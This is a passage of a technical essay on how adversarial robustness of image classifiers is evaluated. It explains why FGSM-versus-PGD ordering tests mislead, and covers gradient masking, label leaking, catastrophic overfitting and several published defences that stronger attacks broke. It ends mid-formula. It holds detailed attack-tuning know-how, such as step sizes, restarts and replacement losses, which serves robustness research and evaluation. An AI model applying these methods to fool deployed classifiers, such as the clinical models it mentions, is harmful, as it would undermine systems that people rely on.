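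Oversized steps cause a different problem. With a step of 2ε, the projection sends every pixel value to one end of its range or the other, so the attack can't settle on anything in between. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy was 44.8% with steps of ε/4 and 46.5% with steps of 2ε, so the larger step made the attack weaker. On a defence with almost no true robustness, the larger step made the attack stronger, and accuracy fell from 17.0% with steps of ε/10 to 4.4% with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the loss unsuitable for gradient-based search, and that PGD with very large steps then works better because it acts as an informed random search. FGSM takes a single large step, so it may beat small-step PGD on a masked model for the same reason.

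When FGSM beats PGD, an evaluator can often tell whether the cause is poor attack settings or gradient masking by changing one thing at a time. If PGD beats FGSM after being given more steps or a different step size, the original settings caused the reversal. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking a version of the model with the defence removed. If FGSM still beats PGD there, the defence cannot be the cause. If FGSM beats PGD only with the defence in place, and does so whatever settings the evaluator tries, masking is the better explanation.

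The usual form of the test can also overlook a failing attack, because it compares totals. Suppose PGD fools a model on 600 of 1,000 images and FGSM fools it on 500, including 50 on which PGD failed. The model passes the test, yet PGD missed adversarial examples on at least 50 images. Robust accuracy is at most 35%, not the 40% measured with PGD alone. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. For the ordering test, this means counting the images that only FGSM fools. If there are any, PGD has missed adversarial examples, even if its total is higher.

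### Gradients that round to zero

One cause of a failed attack lies between masking by the defence and error by the attacker. Classifiers turn their output scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss depends on those probabilities. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i

where z_i is the score for class i, p_i is the probability computed from the scores, y is the correct class, and the sum runs over all the wrong classes. When the model is very confident and right, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every term is small.

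Small terms alone would not stop FGSM or PGD, because both use only the sign of each gradient entry, and 0.0000001 has the same sign as 1,000. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so p_y can round to exactly 1 and the other probabilities to exactly 0. The whole gradient is then zero, so its entries have no sign and the attack does not move the input.

Rounding of this kind stopped PGD in Croce and Hein's experiment with rescaled scores, until they divided the scores by a constant. In their main evaluation of the same model, without rescaling, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 78.9% of images correctly classified, barely below the 81.3% without any attack. AutoAttack, which also uses a replacement loss, left 40.2%.

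The model's developers had reported only 43.2%, so the 78.9% had not misled them, and the defence was moderately robust. The higher figure came from a poor match between the model's confident scores and the attacker's loss. This counts as gradient masking, but it is also the attacker's mistake, because an attacker with full access to the model can rescale the scores.

Rescaling does not always work so well. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke gave its top class a score near 0 and every other class a score near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered the defence's accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then attacked it with a loss that directly measured how close the network's internal representation of an image was to each class's target, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

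The problem also extends beyond defences. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examines how FGSM and PGD fail and finds that zero loss and points where the network has no derivative affect the evaluation of a broad range of deep networks.

### A reversal on a model with no defence

The clearest example of a reversed order comes from *Busting the Paper Ballot*, in which Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The images are greyscale, 40 by 50 pixels, and fall into two classes, marked and blank. None of the models had any defence.

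They worked through the rounding problem by hand for two marks that look much alike. For one, the network's scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but ordinary 32-bit numbers keep their full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the result came out as zero, which made the gradient zero too. For the other mark, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1. The probability of "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶, and neither it nor the gradient was rounded to zero.

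The table shows the percentage of bubbles that two ResNet-20 networks still classified correctly under attack. One was trained only on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles, while the other was also trained on more than 400,000 artificial borderline marks. The last column gives the results of APGD with a replacement loss that does not depend on the rounded probabilities.

| Training images | ε | FGSM | PGD | APGD | APGD, replacement loss |
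|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 4/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 32/255 | 92.4 | 100 | 100 | 92.1 |
| | 255/255 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Clear and borderline | 4/255 | 72.1 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 0 |
| | 32/255 | 65.2 | 16.6 | 64.7 | 0 |
| | 255/255 | 48.0 | 16.6 | 64.4 | 0 |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker may turn the image into any other picture, so a working attack should always succeed. On the network trained on clear bubbles, FGSM succeeded every time, while PGD, APGD and a third iterative attack never did. A defence cannot have caused this complete reversal, because the network had none.

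Mahmood and colleagues attribute the failure of the iterative attacks to zero gradients. When they ran PGD on this network with a small ε, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. That does not explain why FGSM succeeded, because FGSM would not have changed the original image either if the gradient there was zero. The study lists the cross-entropy loss for all four attacks but does not explain the difference.

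At every ε the study tested on this network, accuracy under FGSM was within 0.3 percentage points of accuracy under APGD with the replacement loss. The FGSM run therefore seems to have had a usable gradient that the iterative runs lacked. The proof above shows that, with two classes, APGD with its standard first step could not have done worse than FGSM if both had started from the original image and used the same gradient. The runs must therefore have differed in something besides the number of steps, perhaps the starting point or the way the software computed the gradient.

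Anyone who used the ordering test to choose between the two networks would pick the less robust one. At ε = 32/255, the network trained only on clear bubbles fails the test, with 92.4% accuracy under FGSM and 100% under PGD, but it still has 92.1% accuracy under the strongest attack in the study. The network also trained on borderline marks passes, with 65.2% under FGSM and 16.6% under PGD, but its true robust accuracy is zero.

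For the second network, the result depends on which multi-step attack the evaluator runs. At ε = 255/255, the single-step attack FGSM leaves 48.0% of predictions correct. The network passes the test with PGD, which leaves 16.6% correct, but fails with APGD, which leaves 64.4%.

### Examples made on another model

A single-step attack can also beat a multi-step one when the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target. Such a transfer attack never uses the target's gradients, so the argument that more steps must help doesn't apply.

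Extra steps fit the adversarial example more closely to the substitute, partly by exploiting weaknesses that the target doesn't share. Suppose FGSM raises each model's loss by 2 units, while PGD raises the substitute's loss by 5 units and the target's by only 1.5. PGD is then the stronger attack on the substitute but the weaker one on the target, and this difference doesn't tell us anything about the target's gradients. With different models, PGD could just as well be stronger on both.

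In the white-box setting, keeping any point that fools the model guarantees that a multi-step attack does no worse than a single-step one. When the attack is built on a substitute model, the same rule can make it less effective, because the attacker can check for success only on the substitute. An attack that stops as soon as the substitute makes a mistake may stop just past the boundary between two classes, and the target's boundary is probably in a slightly different place. FGSM, by contrast, always uses the full distance ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, and they note that examples that fool several source models at once transfer better. Both approaches make the attack less dependent on the peculiarities of one model.

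An evaluation can be a transfer attack even if no one calls it that. Gupta and colleagues ran one against the compressive-sensing defence when they left its reconstruction step out of the attack. FGSM may have beaten PGD on MNIST because the reconstruction removed PGD's finer changes more thoroughly than FGSM's coarse ones. If so, the one case in which the ordering test appeared to detect a broken defence shows only that the defence's developers attacked the wrong system.

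## What the gap between the two attacks measures

When both attacks run properly, PGD's lead over FGSM in the number of images fooled measures how much the loss curves within the allowed region. A curved loss is not a sign of robustness, so passing the ordering test by a wide margin doesn't show that a defence is robust. Some of the widest leads on record come from models with almost no robustness.

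### FGSM is exact on a straight slope

For a small change δ to an image x, the first-order approximation of the loss is:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i at the original image, and δᵢ is the change to that value. The attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε without affecting the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. FGSM makes exactly this choice for every pixel value, so its predicted gain is:

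G = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

No allowed change increases the linear approximation of the loss more than the one FGSM chooses. Any weakness in FGSM therefore comes from the difference between that approximation and the real loss.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM finds the best allowed change if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. PGD then computes the same signs at every step and can at best match FGSM. It can do better only if the gradient changes along its path.

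### A limit on PGD's lead

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from a straight slope by the largest error of the approximation:

γ = max over allowed δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ) |

The number γ limits how much PGD's loss can exceed FGSM's. At any allowed point, the predicted gain is at most G and the prediction is too low by at most γ, so the loss is at most L(x) + G + γ. At the FGSM point, the predicted gain is exactly G and the prediction is too high by at most γ, so the loss is at least L(x) + G − γ. These bounds differ by 2γ, so no allowed point has a loss more than 2γ above the loss at the FGSM point.

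The bound also gives a minimum for γ. If PGD reaches a loss 3 units above FGSM's on some image, then γ is at least 1.5 there. A large gap therefore proves that the loss is curved.

Proving robustness requires an upper limit on γ, whereas PGD's lead gives only a lower limit. When the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the model gives the correct label more than half of the probability, so its prediction is correct. Suppose that an image has a loss of 0.1, that G is 0.2, and that γ is known to be at most 0.1. The loss then can't exceed 0.4 anywhere in the allowed region, so the model must be robust on that image. A narrow lead doesn't give an upper limit on γ either, because both attacks may have missed the places where the loss curves most.

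Qin and colleagues estimated γ for CIFAR-10 networks that they had adversarially trained at ε = 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. It was on the order of 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and 0.1 for those trained with four or more. They estimated γ with a 50-step search, which could have missed larger values. If the estimates are right, PGD's loss can exceed FGSM's by up to about 20 on the first group of networks, but only by up to about 0.2 on the second. A difference of 0.2 or less reduces the probability of the correct label by at most 18% of its value.

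*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) also found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. This fits PGD's modest lead over FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, since PGD has little room to improve on FGSM when the network is robust.

### One hundred inputs

A made-up example shows how a model with no robustness can pass the ordering test by a wide margin. Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly before any attack. Each input is a single number, so that the loss is easy to draw, and the attacker can change it by anything from −ε to +ε. There are two classes, so the model is wrong exactly when the loss is above 0.69.

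The table gives the loss at five points for three kinds of input. A smooth curve through the values in each row slopes upwards to the right at the original input.

| Shape of the loss | Inputs | −ε | −ε/2 | Original | +ε/2 | +ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight slope | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Peak on the way | 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Peak on the far side | 40 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

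FGSM jumps straight to +ε. PGD starts at the original input and takes steps of ε/10, always uphill.

- On a straight slope, both attacks end at a loss of 0.9 and fool the model.
- Where there is a peak on the way, FGSM jumps over it and lands at 0.4, so the model is still right. PGD climbs to the peak at 1.0 and fools the model.
- Where the peak is on the far side, FGSM lands at 0.2 and PGD stops on a low hill at 0.5, so both fail. There are adversarial examples near −ε, but the loss falls at first in that direction, and an attack that follows the gradient from the original input goes the other way.

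Accuracy is 70% under FGSM and 40% under PGD, so the model passes the test with a 30-point lead. Its robust accuracy is zero.

The multi-step attack's lead comes entirely from the 30 inputs with a peak on the way, so it doesn't show whether the model is robust on the 40 inputs where both attacks failed. If the model were robust on those 40, both measured accuracies would be unchanged, and the robust accuracy would be 40%.

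PGD's lead over FGSM can also grow without any gain in robustness. Suppose a change in training turned all 30 straight slopes into peaks on the way. Accuracy under FGSM would rise to 100%, accuracy under PGD would stay at 40%, and the lead would double to 60 points.

Random restarts would find the hidden examples in this one-dimensional case. About a quarter of random starts fall to the left of the dip at −ε/2, and from there PGD climbs to −ε. Restarts are much less reliable for images, which have thousands of pixel values. If a start had to fall in one particular quarter of the range for each of just 20 pixel values, the chance of success would be about one in a trillion.

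### When the attack gives away the answer

Training on single-step adversarial examples can produce the change in the made-up example, where FGSM stops working but PGD still works. Such training directly lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM reaches.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 on a mixture of unaltered images and FGSM examples. The network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly. When they attacked it with FGSM at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy rose to 88.7%.

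They call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a single-step attack that doesn't use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without the correct label, and suggests that at small ε the single step may lower the loss.

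On either explanation, FGSM is worse than no attack on such a network, so even a very weak PGD attack can beat it. Kurakin and colleagues advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other single-step attack that uses the correct label. An evaluator can spot severe label leaking without running PGD by checking whether accuracy is higher under FGSM than on unaltered images.

The training still failed when it avoided label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained another Inception v3 on a single-step attack that pushes each image towards the label the network considers least likely. The table shows accuracy in per cent at ε = 16 under that attack and an iterative version of it.

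| Training | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5 | 0.7 |
| Single-step adversarial | 73.9 | 1.5 |

Adversarial training widened the iterative attack's lead over the single-step attack from 29 points to 72, but raised accuracy under the iterative attack by only 0.8 points. Under a different iterative attack, which raises the loss for the correct label, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% compared with 25.9%).

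### One random step

To get round the bend that single-step training puts in the loss near each image, Tramèr and colleagues devised a single-step attack with a random start:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′))

The two moves add up to at most ε, and the attack still computes only one gradient. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each attack made the network misclassify, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. All the attacks target the least likely label.

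| Network | Training | Single step | Random start, single step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22% of images with no attack. A single-step attack raises that error rate by less than five percentage points, or by about 43 if it takes a random half-step before the gradient step.

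This network passes or fails the ordering test depending on which single-step attack the evaluator picks. The two-step attack beats the plain single-step attack by almost 32 points but loses to the random-start version by 6.5 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient at the original image is worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples.

The adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 passes both versions of the test, but its gradients are also masked. On this network, the plain single-step attack reached about 8% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 17% on the ordinary version of the network.

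Tramèr and colleagues also proposed training partly on adversarial examples made on other models as a remedy. The two-step attack beat the random-start attack on the resulting networks, which they took as further evidence that the networks had "meaningful gradients". They did not take it as evidence of white-box robustness, which such a comparison cannot show, and they reported that iterative attacks still broke these networks.

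Training against the random-start attack did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained this way kept more than 90% accuracy under the random-start attack but only 18% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also lose its robustness suddenly, partway through single-step training that had been going well. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it at around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training data, in a CIFAR-10 network they trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255.

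| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD's lead | 3.4 points | 86.7 points |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network passes the ordering test at both times, by 3.4 points when it has some robustness and by 86.7 points when it has none. Anyone who treated a wider gap as stronger evidence of robustness would wrongly judge the collapsed network to be more robust.

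Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random allowed point nearby. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are almost perpendicular. The fall from 0.95 to 0.05 means the gradient at the original image became nearly useless as a guide to the rest of the allowed region. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM.

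The failure also occurs in small networks and with another one-step attack besides FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. When they set that filter to zero, the gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse in training with a different one-step attack.

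Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in more detail by saving the network every few training batches. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with most of the fall taking about 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255, which is less than the limit of 8/255. An evaluator who relied on this attack would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement.

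Pan attributes the collapse to the network's parameters drifting in a direction that barely affects the training loss. Moving the parameters from a robust average to their collapsed values changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Training therefore does almost nothing to reverse the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to react to a particular pattern in its input. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns how the parameters move and the other what the network learns.

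One of Pan's collapsed networks resembles the made-up example of 100 inputs. Its accuracy was 74.0% under FGSM, 43.2% under ten steps of PGD and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The comparison is not exact, because the PGD figure comes from a small set of held-out images. The network passed the ordering test, with accuracy about 31 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, but almost all of its apparent robustness was false.

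A moderate lead for the multi-step attack isn't a reliable sign of collapse either. Pan reports that leads of 15 points also occur in training runs that never collapse. A lead of 70 or 80 points, however, should worry an evaluator.

### Single-step training can work

Not every network trained on single-step examples is fragile. Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting each FGSM training step from a random point in the allowed region. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, where PGD used 50 steps and ten restarts.

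| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Accuracy with no attack is almost the same in every row, so it gives no hint of which networks are robust.

Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of small networks trained on MNIST. At ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, it was 96.8% for a network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. This exact calculation, rather than a comparison of two attacks, showed that single-step training had produced real robustness in this case.

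Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by exposing the network to more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every example in PGD training to a corner of the allowed region, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety was not the important factor.

They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change to the input smaller. For a smooth loss and a short enough step, halving the distance halves the gain that FGSM predicts but cuts the prediction's error to about a quarter. Shorter steps therefore keep the attack where the linear approximation works. In their experiments, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% for random starts and well above the 36.35% for a full step of 8/255. They stopped all three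 runs early to avoid a collapse.

If this explanation is right, random starts should stop helping once ε is large enough, and they do. At ε = 10/255, Wong and colleagues' random-start method ended with 0% accuracy under PGD.

### Keeping the loss straight

A more direct remedy is to penalise curvature during training. Qin and colleagues add two terms to the training loss, one proportional to γ and the other to the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the point where the approximation is worst. When the loss, γ and the predicted change are all small, there is little room for adversarial examples. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

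Penalising curvature also narrows the difference between weak and strong attacks. Qin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 architecture. Adversarial training had higher accuracy under a weak 20-step attack (56.76% against 54.24%), but their method had higher accuracy under their strongest attack, which tries every wrong label in turn (51.13% against 48.79%). The straighter loss made the weak attack a more accurate measure of robustness, so their network scored lower on it despite withstanding the strong attack better.

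Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment. It adds this term to the training loss, where η is a random allowed change:

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

Researchers have since proposed many remedies that need less computation, which *SORA* (2026) groups by their main strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size. One of them, N-FGSM, adds noise that can exceed ε before taking the step. *Make Some Noise* (2022) treats this noise as a way of varying the training images rather than as part of the attack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared about twenty methods with the same network and training schedule. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs,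 and adds a new method by Pan.

| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 |
| ELLE (penalises curvature) | 47.19% | 32.46% | 49 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 |
| Pan's weight reset | 54.63% | 50.45% | 63 |
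| PGD with averaged parameters | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 |

Plain FGSM training does better here than in the earlier experiments because every method in the benchmark averages the network's parameters over time and keeps the version with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images. Both practices protect against a collapse late in training.

The best single-step training methods now come within about half a point of multi-step training with roughly half the computation or less. Pan and Yao warn that testing with PGD alone may overestimate robustness. The results for LIET are consistent with this, since it beats PGD training by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack.

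ELLE has the largest difference between the two attacks, and its accuracy under AutoAttack varied between runs with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce this average and spread. By the same reasoning, the PGD figures suggest that the 3% run had about 37% accuracy under 50-step PGD, so even a fairly long attack would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

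Pan's method penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images, and adds a safeguard against collapse. The training program keeps a running average of the network's parameters and resets the network to that average if accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the safeguard collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while none of the four runs with it collapsed. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

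The safeguard also depends on a PGD attack to detect the collapse. In one of the runs without it, accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images stayed at 59.2%, while accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and about 7.6% under AutoAttack. A safeguard that checked only the held-out images would not have triggered.

### An audit with only the single step

Single-step attacks remain in use for both training and testing. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tests whether AI agents can carry out a written security audit of models that make predictions about patients. Each agent receives a trained model, a dataset and instructions, and has to write the code for the audit itself. The final score combines four measurements:

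- how well the model withstands FGSM
- how well it hides which patients' records were in its training data
- how closely its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes
- how many steps it takes to walk from a patient's data towards the opposite class before the model's answer changes

The audit uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and includes no multi-step gradient attack. The hardened models in the benchmark received adversarial training on FGSM examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their audits correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18.

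These results show that some agents can follow a detailed audit specification and do the calculations correctly, but they can't show that a hardened model resists stronger attacks, because the audit uses the same kind of attack the model was trained on. The ImageNet classifier that scored 88.7% under FGSM would have done very well on such a test. The walk towards the opposite class doesn't use gradients, so masking can't distort its result in the same way, but it counts steps rather than searching for adversarial examples within ε.

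There is no evidence that the clinical models have masked gradients. They are much simpler than image classifiers, and for a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM already finds the worst allowed change. The audit also computes its gradients on a substitute model, and in that setting a single step can work better than several. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 model also fooled a second one 56% of the time, compared with 46% for a basic iterative attack.

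If FGSM overestimates the robustness of a hardened model, an agent that follows the benchmark's instructions exactly will reproduce the overestimate. Grading will not expose the error, because the benchmark compares the agent's results with reference scores from the same specification.

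## Deterministic defences that passed the test and were broken

At least two published defences passed the ordering test by a wide margin but turned out to have almost no robustness. Both were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same answer for the same image, so randomness did not hinder the attacks. In each case, the developers' multi-step attack beat FGSM but stopped long before it had found most of the adversarial examples.

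### An ensemble trained to disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks that classify each image together, here by averaging their predicted probabilities. An adversarial example made for one network often fools similar networks too, so Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that if the networks in an ensemble were less alike, a single change to the image would be less likely to fool them all.

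The method encourages the networks to differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong labels, because networks that differ on the right label make a poor classifier. For an image of a dog, three networks might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and divide the other 0.3 among different labels: car, frog and ship for the first, plane, truck and cat for the second, and bird, deer and horse for the third. Pang and colleagues measure this difference by treating each network's probabilities for the nine wrong labels as a vector, scaling each vector to length 1, and computing the squared volume D that the three vectors span. D is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, as in this example, and 0 if two of them are identical.

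They train the three networks together to minimise

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ − α·H − β·log D

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the networks' cross-entropy losses and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rises as the probability spreads over more labels. The main version uses α = 2 and β = 0.5. The entropy term is necessary because the diversity term has no effect on the best solution by itself. Without the entropy term, each network does best by putting all its probability on the correct label.

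The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, for pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD took ten steps of ε/10.

| Attack | ε | Ordinary ensemble | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| FGSM | 0.02 | 36.5 | 61.7 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6 | 30.4 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4 | 48.4 |

At ε = 0.02, PGD beats FGSM by 31.3 points on the diverse ensemble, so the defence clearly passes the test. But PGD also wins by 29.9 points on the ordinary ensemble, which has no defence. The margins are almost the same, so the only evidence for the defence was its higher accuracy under PGD.

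Most of that improvement came from the entropy term. With β = 0, which removes the diversity term, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 was already 26.8%.

### Strengthening the attack one setting at a time

Tramèr and colleagues correctly suspected that ten steps were too few. They also found it odd that the diverse ensemble seemed to beat an adversarially trained one, by 30.4% to 27.8%, but that comparison mixed two attacks. The 27.8% came from an iterative attack that starts at the original image. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble had scored 32.8%, slightly better than the diverse one.

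They attacked the released networks at ε = 0.01, changing the attack a little at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published PGD attack, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Second attack, starting from misclassified images | 5% |
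| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Pang and colleagues did not report FGSM at ε = 0.01, so the ordering test cannot be applied at that limit. But any change allowed at ε = 0.01 is also allowed at ε = 0.02, so robust accuracy cannot be higher at the larger limit. The result at ε = 0.01 therefore shows that the ensemble also had no robustness at ε = 0.02, where it had passed the test by 31 points.

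Step size made the biggest difference, accounting for almost half of the published accuracy. From a random start, ten steps of ε/10 often stop short of the edge of the allowed range. Steps three times as large can cross the whole range, and they may also carry the attack over small dips in the loss.

The next two rows show that the attack was still making progress when it stopped. Going from 10 to 50 steps gained only six points, so an evaluator might have thought the attack was levelling off, but going from 50 to 250 halved the remaining accuracy. Extra steps beyond 250 made no difference.

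Running the attack three times lowered accuracy from 10% to 7%, so on some images success depended on the random starting point. PGD seemed unable to lower it further, but Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples for the last 7% with the Brendel and Bethge attack, which works in the opposite direction to PGD. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, here changed by up to 0.15, or fifteen times the limit. It then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image, until the change is within the limit. A PGD attack that has stopped improving can therefore still leave some false robustness, though here it left 7 points, compared with 48 for the published attack.

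Croce and Hein attacked the same ensemble at ε = 0.02. They kept the step size of ε/10 but used 100 steps and five restarts, and accuracy fell from the published 30.4% to 0.36%. The full AutoAttack reduced it to 0.00%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from a reported 34.0% to 1.02%. Tramèr and colleagues give a general reason why such combinations fail: if the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples, the model does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

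The ensemble's gradients were not badly masked. The version without adversarial training kept 88.55% accuracy against AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack, so the gradients greatly helped the other attacks. A defence can therefore have little gradient masking and still have no robustness, as an undefended network can.

### The defence that cited the test

Mustafa and colleagues had also cited the ordering test as evidence against gradient masking. Their network keeps its internal representations of different classes far apart. Without adversarial training, it had 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and 27.2% under PGD at ε = 0.03. With PGD adversarial training, the figures were 74.9% and 46.7%. Both versions pass the test easily. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, the same settings Pang and colleagues used.

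They also ran an attack against their own training loss, in case the usual cross-entropy loss was the wrong target. This was a sensible attempt at an adaptive attack (one designed for a specific defence), but it lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%.

Croce and Hein then tested a network released by the developers. It classified 89.16% of unaltered images correctly, but under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 its accuracy was 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. Croce and Hein list the previously reported accuracy as 32.32%, which lies between the PGD results for the two versions in the original paper, so the released network may not be identical to either version. It comes from the same defence, though, and almost none of its apparent robustness was real.

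More steps were not enough to expose this. With 100 steps and five restarts, PGD left 17.0% accuracy at a step size of ε/10, 13.8% at ε/4 and 4.4% at 2ε. On the diverse ensemble, by contrast, a longer run with the original step size had been almost enough by itself. This network's loss seems to have been harder to maximise, so the original attack was both too short and badly suited to the model.

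The weak attack also reversed the ranking of defences. In one comparison at ε = 0.03, Mustafa and colleagues reported 49.1% accuracy under PGD for their network and 43.7% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the network Mustafa and colleagues released had 0.28% accuracy, and a network from Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%.

### Logit pairing

A third defence failed for similar reasons, although the published results don't show whether it passed the ordering test. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to make adversarial training effective on ImageNet, where it had achieved little. Logits are the scores that a network gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss:

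λ · (average distance between the logits for x and the logits for x′)

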